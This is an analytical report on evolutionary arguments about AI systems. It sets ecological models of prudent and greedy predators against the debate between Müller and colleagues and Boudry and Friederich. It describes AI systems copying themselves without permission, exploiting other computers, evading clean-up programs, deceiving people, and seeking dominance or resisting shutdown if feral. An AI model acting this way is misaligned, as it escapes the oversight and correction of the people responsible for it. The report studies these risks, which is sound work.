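*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, starts from replication instead of the market. It calls an AI system evolvable if Darwinian evolution can act on its parts, its learning rules and the conditions in which people deploy it. In its breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which variants reproduce. In its ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the goal, and whatever spreads or persists becomes more common.

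Breeding of this kind already happens. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* cites Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve prompts through repeated variation and selection. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. Müller and his co-authors consider catastrophe less likely under breeding than in an ecosystem.

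Some of their evidence about ecosystems comes from Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Programs that copied themselves competed there for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no goal. Some evolved into parasites, which skipped resource-intensive steps in copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. The neighbours evolved resistance, other programs evolved to exploit the parasites, and when cooperative programs appeared, cheats invaded them. Tierra is good evidence that cheats evolve readily, even in very simple systems. It is weaker evidence about overuse, because the programs could not deplete the supply of processor time, however much they used.

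AI systems could evolve faster than animals because they can inherit whole abilities at once. An adapter is a small add-on that changes how a model behaves, and a merge combines the parameters of two or more models. Both can transfer an ability from one lineage to another, much as bacteria pass each other genes for antibiotic resistance. A more aggressive way of collecting data could therefore spread without its original lineage having to outcompete the others.

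Swapping modules also resembles migration, which weakens selection between groups by making them more alike. If every developer's systems soon pick up the same modules, no group stays restrained long enough to benefit. A module that limited requests could be copied just as easily, but it would become common only if it helped the systems that carried it or if people insisted on it.

According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, AI systems and people draw on the same energy, computing power and data. On this argument, an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later take what people need, even if it were neither clever nor hostile. Müller and his co-authors point to the cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis changed the atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. The comparison is useful because cyanobacteria still exist. The oxygen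 they produced did most of its harm to other organisms, so there was little selection for cyanobacteria that produced less of it.

### Why partial control may backfire

The paper also warns that an imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that a million unauthorised copies of an AI system are running, and 100 of them have an inherited trait that hides them from a clean-up program. Each clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the visible copies, and the survivors then copy themselves until there are a million again. The hidden copies rise from 0.01 per cent of the population to 1 per cent after one clean-up, 50 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. If the program deleted only half of the visible copies each time, the hidden ones would become a majority after 14 clean-ups.

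The danger in this example comes from regrowth. If the survivors could not copy themselves, three clean-ups by the stronger program would leave about 100 copies in all. The danger therefore depends largely on whether AI systems can reproduce without permission, and the answer has been changing quickly. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper said that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. By July, Müller and colleagues were citing experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting and had exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They add that evolution did not produce these abilities, but that they could make an ecosystem possible.

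Breeding AI systems might erode human control even if none escape. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive them. Other people also select AI systems. Müller and his co-authors, quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, write that a company may select for docility while platforms select for engagement and attackers for offensive capability. They were objecting to *The Selfish Machine* (2025), in which Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argued against Hendrycks that selection by people with foresight need not favour selfishness. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

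Rana and Singh sum up the proposed remedies as controlling replication, controlling heredity and reshaping selection. A person would have to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy or host itself. Reviewers would check where adapters and merges came from, and routine testing would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. The authors also want licences, staged releases and audits. Above all, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want human control of reproduction to be centralised and complete. This follows from the argument about antibiotics, but it would be hard to achieve when anyone can download and modify some models.

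These measures would do little to limit how much each system takes from a shared resource, and exploiters can destroy that resource even if no one makes new copies.

### Hanson's race for the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) had already described a case in which selection favours speed whatever most of the competitors want. He imagines colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony grows at one star, then launches "seeds" towards others, and most of the seeds die on the way. Whoever reaches a star first gets it, because nobody can enforce property rights at a frontier where seeds travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Colonies have different values and act independently, but after long enough the leading edge consists of those that advanced fastest.

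Let x be the distance a seed travels and T the time from one landing to the next. Colonists at the leading edge behave as if they were maximising

x/T, subject to G ≥ 1,

where G is the average number of seeds from each colony that survive the journey. If G were below 1, the lineage would die out.

Suppose the next star is 10 light years away, the journey takes 20 years and one seed in 1,000 survives it. A new colony has enough resources for one seed and doubles them every century. After about 1,000 years it can launch 1,000 seeds, and one should survive. If it waits another century, it can expect two survivors, but a faster lineage may have taken the star before they arrive.

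Colonists in Hanson's model can sometimes gain by delaying their departure, although the title suggests that the winners strip each star as fast as they can. Each stop has fixed costs, so a colony that is still growing fast may do better to stay longer and send a larger fleet further. Hanson identifies two cases in which colonists should not launch until local growth slows. The wave can also leave vast resources unused, because the few colonists who remain behind are in a hurry to catch up. Colonists who show restraint lose the race when it slows them down, and nobody at the frontier gains by looking after a star for those who come later.

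The commons here is the supply of unclaimed stars, which differs from a pasture that everyone grazes at once. Hanson suggests that a similar analysis might apply to companies "colonising" new product designs. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that some of humanity's descendants might use up their environment as fast as possible while others develop it sustainably, and he said explicitly that the mix depends on how strongly they coordinate.

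### Winning by comparison

Hammond and colleagues consider pressures closer to those on present AI. They think selection could favour aggression, dishonesty and spite in AI systems, as it may have done in humans. This might happen if people select systems for how well they perform relative to others, so that one system gains when another loses, or if systems compete to control a limited resource.

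A developer who ranked the players in the four-player game would still keep the lone exploiter after its score had fallen below those of members of a fully restrained group. Ranking can even reward pure waste, because an assistant that gives up one unit to make its only rival lose three improves its relative position.

Hammond and colleagues describe this as a plausible risk, and list as an open question whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict. The starting model also seems to matter. In a simulation they describe, cooperation stayed high over the generations in populations of one company's model and declined in populations of another's. They regard training as the most prominent selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, but think replacement by users and developers could become more important. If so, a developer could still train systems to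 hold back, but that restraint would later have to survive competition.

### What the position assumes

The case for exploitation depends on there being many independent competitors. Hendrycks imagines an optimistic scenario in which a single company, OpenMind, dominates AI as Google dominates search, and its researchers' intentions shape nearly every system. He considers this highly improbable, but it shows that the number of separate decision-makers matters more than the number of copies. A developer that sets the request limit for a million assistants, and is responsible for all of them, bears the damage they do to one another, like a farmer who owns every animal on the pasture. When there are many separate owners, as in the larger groups of the common-pool game, a lone exploiter bears too little of the damage to end up worse off.

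The burden also has to fall on others. It does when crawlers overload a free website, and at Hanson's frontier, where the winners have already moved on. This is less true of energy and computing power, because somebody usually pays for them. If an assistant uses twice as much electricity, the bill roughly doubles, so whoever pays it has a reason to prefer an assistant that uses less. But the bill leaves out some of the harm, such as higher prices for everybody else, and a system that ran on other people's computers without permission would avoid the bill altogether.

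For exploiters to spread, selection must also work faster than the resource declines. In the four-player game, the exploiter's income held up for 12 rounds, so users who reconsidered every three rounds would have had four chances to copy it before its income fell. Exploiters are therefore less likely to spread in a service that slows down within a minute than in a fishery that takes decades to fail. Quick selection can also help a damaged resource recover, since users may drop exploiters as fast as they adopted them, but only if enough of the stock is left to regrow.

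## The case that selection can reward restraint

The winners of Hanson's race avoid the damage they do by leaving for the next star. Most predators cannot leave so easily, and they and their young depend on the prey around them. Some biologists think this can lead selection to favour predators that eat less than they could.

### Slobodkin's prudent predator

The American ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin proposed in 1960 that predators evolve to be prudent, catching enough prey to sustain their own population but not so many that the prey run out. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg, 2022) traces the idea to a comparison between wild food chains and laboratory harvests. Energy passed from prey to predator in the wild about as efficiently as experimenters could achieve by harvesting captive grazers, so wild predators seemed to be taking nearly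 the best possible catch.

In 1973 John Maynard Smith, who had devised the haystack model, and Montgomery Slatkin rejected the proposal, arguing that prudence could evolve only by group selection, which they thought unlikely. The Conversation's *Animals have evolved to avoid overexploiting their resources* speculates that Cold War hostility to communism helped turn biologists against the idea, but the objection was reasonable regardless of politics.

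Once biologists rejected prudence, they needed another explanation for why predators and prey coexist at all. In a standard model of one predator and one prey species, the two coexist without large swings in numbers only if the predator's attack rate falls within a roughly tenfold range. If the rate is lower, the predator starves, and if it is higher, the swings grow until the prey die out, followed by the predator. Yet hunting methods, defences and the abundance of prey differ so much in nature that, according to Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg, chance alone would spread attack rates across far more than a hundredfold range. Studies of food webs suggest that the relevant traits evolve more slowly in prey than in predators, which counts against one alternative explanation, that prey evolve faster because losing a chase kills them but only deprives the predator of a meal.

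### Why greedy predators can lose

Models that divide the landscape into patches revived Slobodkin's idea. Suppose a greedy mutant appears among prudent predators on an island. It eats more than its neighbours and leaves more young, so its descendants eventually take over. They eat the prey faster than the prey can breed, and once the prey are gone, any predators that haven't reached another island starve. A prudent colony nearby grows more slowly, but it sends out young year after year, and some of them settle islands that greedy colonies emptied and prey have since recolonised. Greedy predators can therefore take over every island they reach and still become rarer overall, if their colonies die out before they have replaced themselves.

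Williams and his allies had objected that groups die out too slowly for selection among them to matter. Gilpin (1975), in *Group Selection in Predator-Prey Communities*, answered with a model in which predator and prey numbers interact so that small advantages to selfish individuals can wipe out their group. Groups of exploiters then die out quickly, so selection among groups can be fast.

Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, gives a formula that shows how much speed matters. Each individual puts a share z of its effort into competing with its neighbours, at the expense of the group's output. As before, r is the fraction of the variation that lies between groups, and s is how often groups compete compared with individuals. Selection then favours

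z = (1 − r) / (1 − r + rs).

When r is one half, z is 50 per cent if groups compete as often as individuals do, and rises to 91 per cent if groups compete only a tenth as often.

In 2002, Rauch, Sayama and Bar-Yam described a model without fixed islands in *Relationship between Measures of Fitness and Time Scale in Evolution*. Each square of a grid is empty or holds a healthy or infected host, and the pathogen is the equivalent of the predator. At each step, healthy hosts may breed into empty neighbouring squares, while infected hosts may die or infect healthy neighbours. The pathogen's infectiousness, meaning its chance of infecting a neighbour, can change slightly whenever it spreads. In a thoroughly mixed population the most infectious strain would always win, but on the grid infectiousness settled at a moderate level, below the point at which the pathogen would have driven its hosts extinct.

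Greedier strains kept appearing. They grew much faster than the stable type at first, but began to decline after about 30 generations, fell behind it after about 200, and then died out. Anyone who had compared the strains after 100 generations would have concluded that greed was the better strategy.

The greedy strains failed because infection passed only between neighbours. Their descendants lived next to one another and ran short of hosts together, so assortment arose without any ability to recognise kin. Goodnight, Rauch and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution in spatial predator-prey models and the "prudent predator"*, argue that neither kin selection nor group selection can describe what happens in such models. Lion and Boots (2010), in *Are parasites "prudent" in space?*, disagree, arguing that kin selection explains milder parasites without any new mechanism. But their calculation follows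 only pairs of neighbouring hosts, and they concede that it misses cases where a strain wipes out a whole cluster. Those die-offs limit the greedy strains on Rauch's grid. Both sides accept that restraint can evolve in such models, but they disagree over how to describe the result.

Whether selection favours restraint can also depend on which trait evolves. In *Evolutionary dynamics of prey exploitation in a metapopulation of predators*, Pels, de Roos and Sabelis (2002) simulated predators that moved between short-lived patches of prey, and let one trait evolve at a time. When the predators evolved how fast they ate or how readily they left a patch, the system survived and fairly prudent strategies won. When they evolved how efficiently they converted prey into offspring, predators and prey always went extinct everywhere. Prudence therefore depended on some outside limit to efficiency. It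 also depended on predators rarely having to share a patch with a second group, since under the winning strategies a patch had usually died out before another group arrived.

An experiment with predatory mites gives some support for a link between leaving early and exploiting a patch slowly. The mite, *Phytoseiulus persimilis*, drifts through the air from one patch of prey to another. *Artificial selection for timing of dispersal in predatory mites* describes how biologists bred some lines from mites that left early and others from mites that left late. Prey lasted longer on patches with the early leavers, and those patches sent out more dispersing mites in total. Breeding for early departure might instead have produced mites that killed prey wastefully. However, the experimenters did the selecting here, as they did with Wade's beetles.

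### Lifetime multiplied by spread

Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg measure the success of a population with attack rate a as

R(a) = L(a)b(a).

L(a) is the average time such a population lasts in a patch, and b(a) is the rate at which it founds populations in other patches. R(a) is therefore the average number of populations it founds before it dies out. A higher attack rate makes it easier to get established in a new patch, so b rises, though by less and less. In their simulations, L fell as the attack rate rose.

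An invented example shows how a middling appetite can win. Suppose that a colony with appetite a founds 0.1a new colonies a year when there are free patches to settle. Each year it has a 4 per cent chance of losing its patch to bad luck or rivals, plus a further a² per cent chance of eating its prey to extinction. Doubling the appetite then doubles the rate of founding but quadruples the risk of running out of prey:

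R(a) = 0.1a / (0.04 + 0.01a²).

| Appetite | Expected lifetime, in years (L) | Colonies founded per year (b) | Colonies founded in a lifetime (R) | R when spreading is easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Predators with an appetite of 2 do best, although a predator with an appetite of 8 would displace them in any patch they shared. Their advantage shows once the landscape is crowded. If 60 per cent of patches are full and colonists that land there fail, colonies with an appetite of 2 establish exactly one successor each on average, while those with an appetite of 4 establish only 0.8 and dwindle.

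The ranking is different in an empty landscape, where it also matters how soon a lineage founds new colonies. R measures only how many it founds. Colonies with an appetite of 4 increase by 20 per cent a year there (40 per cent founded, 20 per cent lost), while those with an appetite of 2 increase by only 12 per cent. In this example, selection favours restraint when there is little room left to expand.

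Easier spreading also raises the best appetite, because it brings more rivals to each patch. If it only doubled the rate at which colonies found new ones, every value of R would double and an appetite of 2 would still be best. The last column of the table doubles that rate and also raises the yearly chance of losing a patch for reasons unrelated to appetite from 4 to 16 per cent. The best appetite is then 4, because a prudent colony is less likely to survive long enough to benefit from the prey it saves.

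Simulations in *The effect of spatial structure on the evolution of predator-prey interactions* (Messinger and Ostling, 2008) also produced higher attack rates when migration between patches was higher, because migration favoured predators that competed well over predators that persisted.

Epidemiologists have long measured a parasite's success with a similar product, multiplying the rate at which an infected host infects others by how long the infection lasts (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015, *The adaptive evolution of virulence*). In these models, restraint evolves if a parasite cannot raise the infection rate without shortening the infection. Cressler and colleagues report that demonstrations of this trade-off are surprisingly uncommon, and that few of the experiments measured the quantities in the theory.

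The evidence is stronger for one of the theory's predictions, that parasites passed from parent to offspring should do less harm because they need their hosts to survive and breed. Among the nematode worms that infest fig wasps, for instance, species that spread more between unrelated wasps do more damage.

### Predators with several kinds of prey

Patch models with one predator and one prey species predict local cycles of boom and bust, but ecologists see these too rarely for the models to be a general explanation. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg propose a mechanism that does not require such cycles and depends instead on most predators eating several kinds of prey.

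A greedy predator that reaches a new community multiplies quickly, and its favourite prey suffers most. If the predator ate nothing else, its numbers would fall and the prey could recover. But other prey keep the predator numerous, so the favourite disappears and the predator survives on what is left. By then its greed no longer helps it multiply, yet it still suffers more from competition than a prudent predator would. A later event, such as a disease or the arrival of a competitor, then wipes it out.

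The two biologists tested this in simulated communities that began with 10 consumer species (predators or grazers) and 20 species for them to eat. They then added new species one at a time. Each new consumer inherited its general attack rate, with a small random change, from a consumer already present. Whether the first consumers had high or low attack rates, the average settled at about the same level, and the community grew to more than 100 consumer species.

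That result depended partly on mutation. The typical mutation in the model lowered the attack rate by about 10 per cent, and only about a fifth of mutations raised it. The authors justify this downward bias by noting that harmful mutations tend to degrade any trait that selection does not maintain. Without the bias, R(a) still seems to have a peak, but at an attack rate so high that all the consumers would eventually die out. The shorter survival of greedy populations is therefore not enough by itself to produce prudence.

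Their evidence from nature includes four invasive species that boomed, depleted their food and later declined:

- Signal crayfish from North America multiplied in most of the 44 Swedish lakes where people had introduced them. About 41 per cent of the populations later collapsed, after an average of 10.8 years, and neither eels nor crayfish plague explained it.
- Argentine ants had vanished from 40 per cent of 150 sites in New Zealand, after surviving for 10 to 18 years. Other ants then recovered.
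- Lionfish on reefs in the Bahamas increased by about 71 per cent a year and then levelled off. On some reefs they later fell by up to 99 per cent within four years.
- A comb jelly broke out in the Black Sea in 1989, and anchovies declined sharply. Its numbers fell about fivefold over the next three years, and fell again after one of its own predators arrived in 1997.

The crayfish and ants fit the theory best, because their collapses came long after the boom and had no obvious outside cause. The new predator can explain the comb jelly's second decline. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg accept that only a systematic survey could show how common the pattern is. All four cases show greedy populations failing, but they don't show prudent ones evolving.

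Species in their native waters provide other evidence. When a fish stock's breeding adults fall to a fifth of their natural mass, the number of young fish that mature each year typically falls only to about 80 per cent of its natural level. This figure recurs across many stocks, and the authors think the limit on greed explains it. Marine animals that drift or swim in open water also filter or catch food at rates barely sufficient to sustain them. Water fleas, which live in fresh water where food is more plentiful, filter or catch food at about a tenth of the rate of marine copepods, small crustaceans with a similar way of life. Prudence would produce that difference, but so might saving energy where food is easy to find.

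### Where restraint fails to evolve

Lion and Boots show that keeping interactions local is not enough to favour restraint. In their simplest model, where hosts never die and can be reinfected as soon as they recover, parasites evolved to exploit their hosts equally hard whether infection was local or global. Local infection favoured milder parasites only if hosts died and left empty places, or if recovered hosts stayed immune for a long time. Under either condition, a parasite that spreads quickly through its neighbourhood leaves its descendants surrounded by empty places or immune hosts, so they cannot spread. In the simplest model, those descendants can reinfect nearby hosts as soon as the hosts recover.

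Frank also argues that if a group's output is fixed whatever its members do, restraint cannot raise it, and selection favours competition however closely related the members are.

Partly local spread can favour more harm than complete mixing. In Lion and Boots's model of a deadly parasite that spreads mostly to neighbours but sometimes over long distances, virulence (the harm a parasite does to its host) peaked at an intermediate level of long-distance spread. Over a wide range of these levels, virulence was higher than in a population with no local structure.

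The resource must also be local. Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026), in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, simulated people who inherited or imitated harvesting habits, group markers and rules about sharing and monitoring. Restrained harvesters never took more than the maximum sustainable yield, while unrestrained ones took as much as they physically could. When each patch had its own resource, individual selection still favoured overuse, but selection among groups outweighed it and restraint persisted. When everybody drew on one global resource, a restrained group saved it for its rivals as much as for itself, so individual and group selection both favoured overuse, and the resource and population collapsed in every run.

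Differences between places can also push evolution towards exploitation. Sato, Dieckmann and Sasaki (2024), in *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence*, compared pathogens in identical host populations with pathogens in populations that had the same averages but varied from place to place. They varied the hosts' movement, birth rates, carrying capacities (the numbers each place could support) and loss of immunity. All four kinds of variation favoured more virulent pathogens. Variation of 10 per cent around the average raised virulence by 10.5 to 19.1 per cent, depending on what varied.

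This happens because places with many uninfected hosts favour virulence and also contribute most to the pathogen's future generations. Suppose selection pushes virulence up with a strength of 3 in one population and down with a strength of 3 in another. If both populations contributed equally, the two effects would cancel out. If the first supplies 60 per cent of the pathogen's descendants and the second 40 per cent, the overall push is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3, or 0.6 upwards. The model assumes that hosts mix freely within each population, so it leaves out the local clustering that favours restraint on Rauch's grid. Sato and colleagues leave combining the two effects to future work.

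Finally, a restrained strategy may keep out rivals once it is common but be unable to displace a less restrained one. *Optimum foraging area in a three-trophic food chain* (2026) describes simulations in which no rival could invade a population of predators that foraged over a medium-sized area. But those predators could not invade populations that already foraged over larger areas, so the outcome depended on which strategy was common first.

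### Patches, lifetimes and spread for AI systems

These models concern predators, parasites and people, so applying them to AI is this report's own analogy. A patch would be a local resource that an AI system depends on and can spoil for itself, such as the database of an office where an assistant works. The lifetime would be how long the assistant and its later versions stay in use there, until the database fails or the office drops them. Spread would be how often that use leads to use elsewhere, because somebody copies the prompt, recommends the assistant or builds a new system from it.

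Suppose one assistant floods the database with queries. It answers faster than a frugal assistant and wins four times as many recommendations a month, but the office removes it after a month. If the frugal assistant stays for two years, it spreads a quarter as fast but lasts 24 times as long, so it reaches six times as many offices in its lifetime. As with the predators, that advantage matters most when few new offices are left to win. While the market is still growing quickly, the greedy assistant could initially spread further.

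The analogy is weakest on distance, because a predator has to survive a journey, whereas a prompt can reach a thousand offices before the first database fails. This makes the population of AI systems closer to a mixed one than to Rauch's grid. Offices with plenty of spare capacity may also tolerate greedy assistants for longer and make more of the recommendations, just as places rich in hosts favour virulent pathogens. Nothing in AI obviously corresponds to the harmful mutations that kept attack rates down in the food-web model, since developers try to make each version more capable than the last.

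Even this loose analogy holds only if the damage stays in the office and lasts long enough to matter. A database that recovers within a minute is like a host that can be reinfected immediately. If all the offices draw on a single outside service, they share one patch, as in the global-resource runs of Zandee and colleagues. The frugal assistant then leaves more of the service for the greedy one.

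## The case that people, not nature, select AI systems

People decide which AI systems to copy and which to drop, whereas nobody decides which wild predators breed. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think this difference undermines Hendrycks's argument. In *The Selfish Machine*, they grant that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but deny that AI would therefore become selfish. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient.

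### More and less Darwinian

Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in what he calls a Darwinian space. Its dimensions include how accurately offspring copy their parents, whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses are marginal because they multiply without mutating.

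Boudry and Friederich put AI systems towards the marginal end. Developers borrow from rivals, so lineages become tangled, and a new version is often a large redesign, whereas most animals differ only slightly from their parents. More importantly, people have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they choose which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider that choice the most important factor, because a breeder with clear aims can shape a population even when its variations arise at random.

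The first two differences offer little protection by themselves. Bacteria also swap genes across lineages, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, but still evolve resistance to antibiotics. The argument depends mainly on who does the selecting.

### Domesticated and feral

Biologists usually tell domesticated populations from feral ones by whether people control their reproduction, and that control can be partial. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. According to Boudry and Friederich, AI systems have so far been fully domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) similarly assumes that AIs design their successors, but that people control the computers and so decide which successors run.

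Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army that bred AI systems for lethality would fully control their reproduction, as breeders of fighting dogs do.

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He begins with a definition broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions about selfishness that hold only where there is no breeder. Hendrycks set aside the distinction between breeding and selection without a breeder because it has little theoretical importance in biology, but the example of dogs suggests that it matters a great deal for predicting behaviour.

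An AI that already valued its own survival might behave well only until people had chosen it. Boudry and Friederich accept this, but point out that this scenario assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For evolution to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against it.

Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich expect that AIs would seek dominance and resist shutdown if they went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money over many generations. They cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined millions of robots fighting behind a wall for control of a factory that builds the winners' offspring. But escaped AIs might be intelligent enough to plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind.

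Domesticated species can still escape human control. Domestication can make animals and plants less able to thrive in the wild, but some have gone feral anyway, according to the review *Getting Back to Nature*.

### Docile systems from a ruthless market

Hendrycks also argued that competition would force developers to accept dangerous systems, whatever they preferred. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard, thanks to better engineering, regulation and customers who care about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other sources, although some early critics similarly expected competition to erode its safety standards.

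Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from these technologies in important ways. Reactor regulators can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI system could fail in many more ways. Engineers also understand reactors better than they understand the models they train. But they argue that neither difference gives selfish systems an advantage, and that farmers bred crops for millennia without knowing about genes. That history is only partly reassuring, because by their own account potatoes often turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

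### The 2026 exchange

In their April paper on evolvable AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that Boudry and Friederich had assumed centralised control, when users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answered in an essay, then condensed it into a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He compares these groups to the thousands of people who bred medieval crops and dogs without a central programme. Selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding, and he thinks their differences make it less likely that one selfish type of AI will emerge everywhere.

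Boudry doesn't dispute that attackers and online platforms may select for harmful traits, but he compares the result to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. He traces the harm in both cases to what people want. He responds to the worry that breeding for intelligence will weaken human control with the example of chess programs, which have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Chess is an easy case, however, because playing better gives a program no influence over who copies it.

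They also disagreed about how closely current methods resemble evolution in the wild. Müller and his co-authors cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI coding agents rewrite their own code and the better versions produce further versions. Boudry pointed out that researchers chose the coding tests that determine which agents produce new versions.

In July, Müller and colleagues replied that breeders can miss a rare catastrophic failure because they judge a system by its behaviour. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, but a million uses a day would produce about 100. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged by behaviour. That is true, but AI developers, unlike dog breeders, can release a million identical copies at once.

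The reply also cited deception, which could give AI systems leverage over people and eventually help the systems reproduce. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate text written by people who do. A moth whose false eyes fool predators leaves more copies of its genes, but he sees no such benefit to a model in use. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly argues that language models lack the drive to maintain themselves that natural selection gave organisms. Even if both are right, a system can overuse a resource without such a drive; for the assistants on the rate-limited service, instructions to answer quickly are enough.

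Boudry also objected to the April paper's question about whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", arguing that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals and that AI has no such history. Müller and his co-authors replied that their point was that people knew how such diseases could emerge and could have regulated the routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

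### Facts and the burden of proof

Experiments can show how close AI systems are to reproducing by themselves, but the dispute over precaution is about what people should do before the answer is clear.

Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution can itself do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He still sees a case for special caution about irreversible catastrophes. The Rio wording is also more modest than Müller and colleagues' use of it, because judging whether a measure is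 cost-effective requires considering its costs.

Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the burden of proof matters mainly for more restrictive measures, such as centralised control over all copying.

Rana and Singh want regulators to test for the conditions of evolution directly. They would ask whether an AI system can:

- create new copies or instances of itself;
- pass on prompts, memories, code or other changes;
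- produce variants, for example by rewriting or merging its parts;
- face selection, whether by benchmarks, sales or success in evading control;
- act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots.

Under these proposals, developers of powerful agents would keep records of each system's lineage, and could not release one that acquires cloud computing or deploys itself without supervision. The proposed question is "Can this system become a lineage?" The proposals would help detect feral AI, but none of the five properties measures how much a system takes from a shared resource.

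### Can AI systems reproduce and vary without people?

In 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found no credible threat of self-replication from the five models they tested. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of relevant tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread, but struggled to pass identity checks or set up lasting copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now old, and the experiments that Müller and his co-authors cited in July 2026 included unauthorised copying onto other people's machines. Recent evidence on copying supports their view more than Boudry's.

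Evolution also requires copies to vary in ways that they pass on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested this with models small enough to retrain in every generation. The "genome" is a short computer program that runs in a sealed environment, where it builds a new model and trains it to reproduce the program's text. The new model then writes out the text from what it has learned, and any mistakes become mutations in the next generation.

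In the first lineage, about 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. All the mutations were fatal, because almost any change breaks a program. Hintze then added comment lines, which the computer ignores. One mutant had a harmless spelling mistake in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited it. To see whether selection could improve copying, he gave 100 deliberately poor copiers equal amounts of computing, so that those that needed less of it to train could produce more offspring. The average share of exact copies among their offspring rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent in 16 generations.

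The rule for choosing parents strongly affected the outcome. In an earlier run, Hintze chose them by the speed of copying alone. A mutant that hardly trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation.

### Why perfect copying stops evolution

A large language model agent can reproduce by copying the file that holds its weights, the numbers set during training, without having to write out a program. The copy is exact. Hintze argues that such a lineage can multiply but cannot evolve, because it produces no new variants for selection to act on.

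He also found that selection can lead to this state. In another experiment, small models copied their own weights with random changes, and people scored only how well a controller in the model's output played a simple game of catching falling blocks. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out as harmful changes accumulated. Twelve survived by "freezing", in which a mutation disabled the instruction that made the random changes, so every copy was perfect.

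An invented example shows why a perfect copier wins. Suppose mutation kills 5 per cent of the offspring of ordinary copiers in each generation, while a perfect copier loses none. If perfect copiers start as 1 per cent of the population, they will make up half of it after about 90 generations, even if they play the game no better than the rest. The population becomes more reliable but can no longer improve. When Hintze gave perfect copies a fitness of zero to prevent this, all 80 further populations died out.

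The result supports Boudry's case, with some limits. Perfect copying prevents new variants but does not stop selection among existing ones. If several models copied themselves perfectly and one took more of a shared resource, it could still displace the others. Prompts and memories can also vary while the model itself stays the same. And a model could copy its weights and then train the copy on new material, which Hintze discusses but did not test.

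His remaining experiment suggests that large models will not soon evolve by training their offspring from scratch. He used Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial model, to generate text and trained a new model on it. After about two days on a high-end chip, the new model had recovered only a third of the original's lead over random guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimates that training 100 such models to a better standard would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Tiny models are a more immediate concern. Five of the nine leading models he tried could write a working genome for a tiny model, and he warns that somebody could breed such replicators to exploit security weaknesses.

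### Worms and escapes from tests

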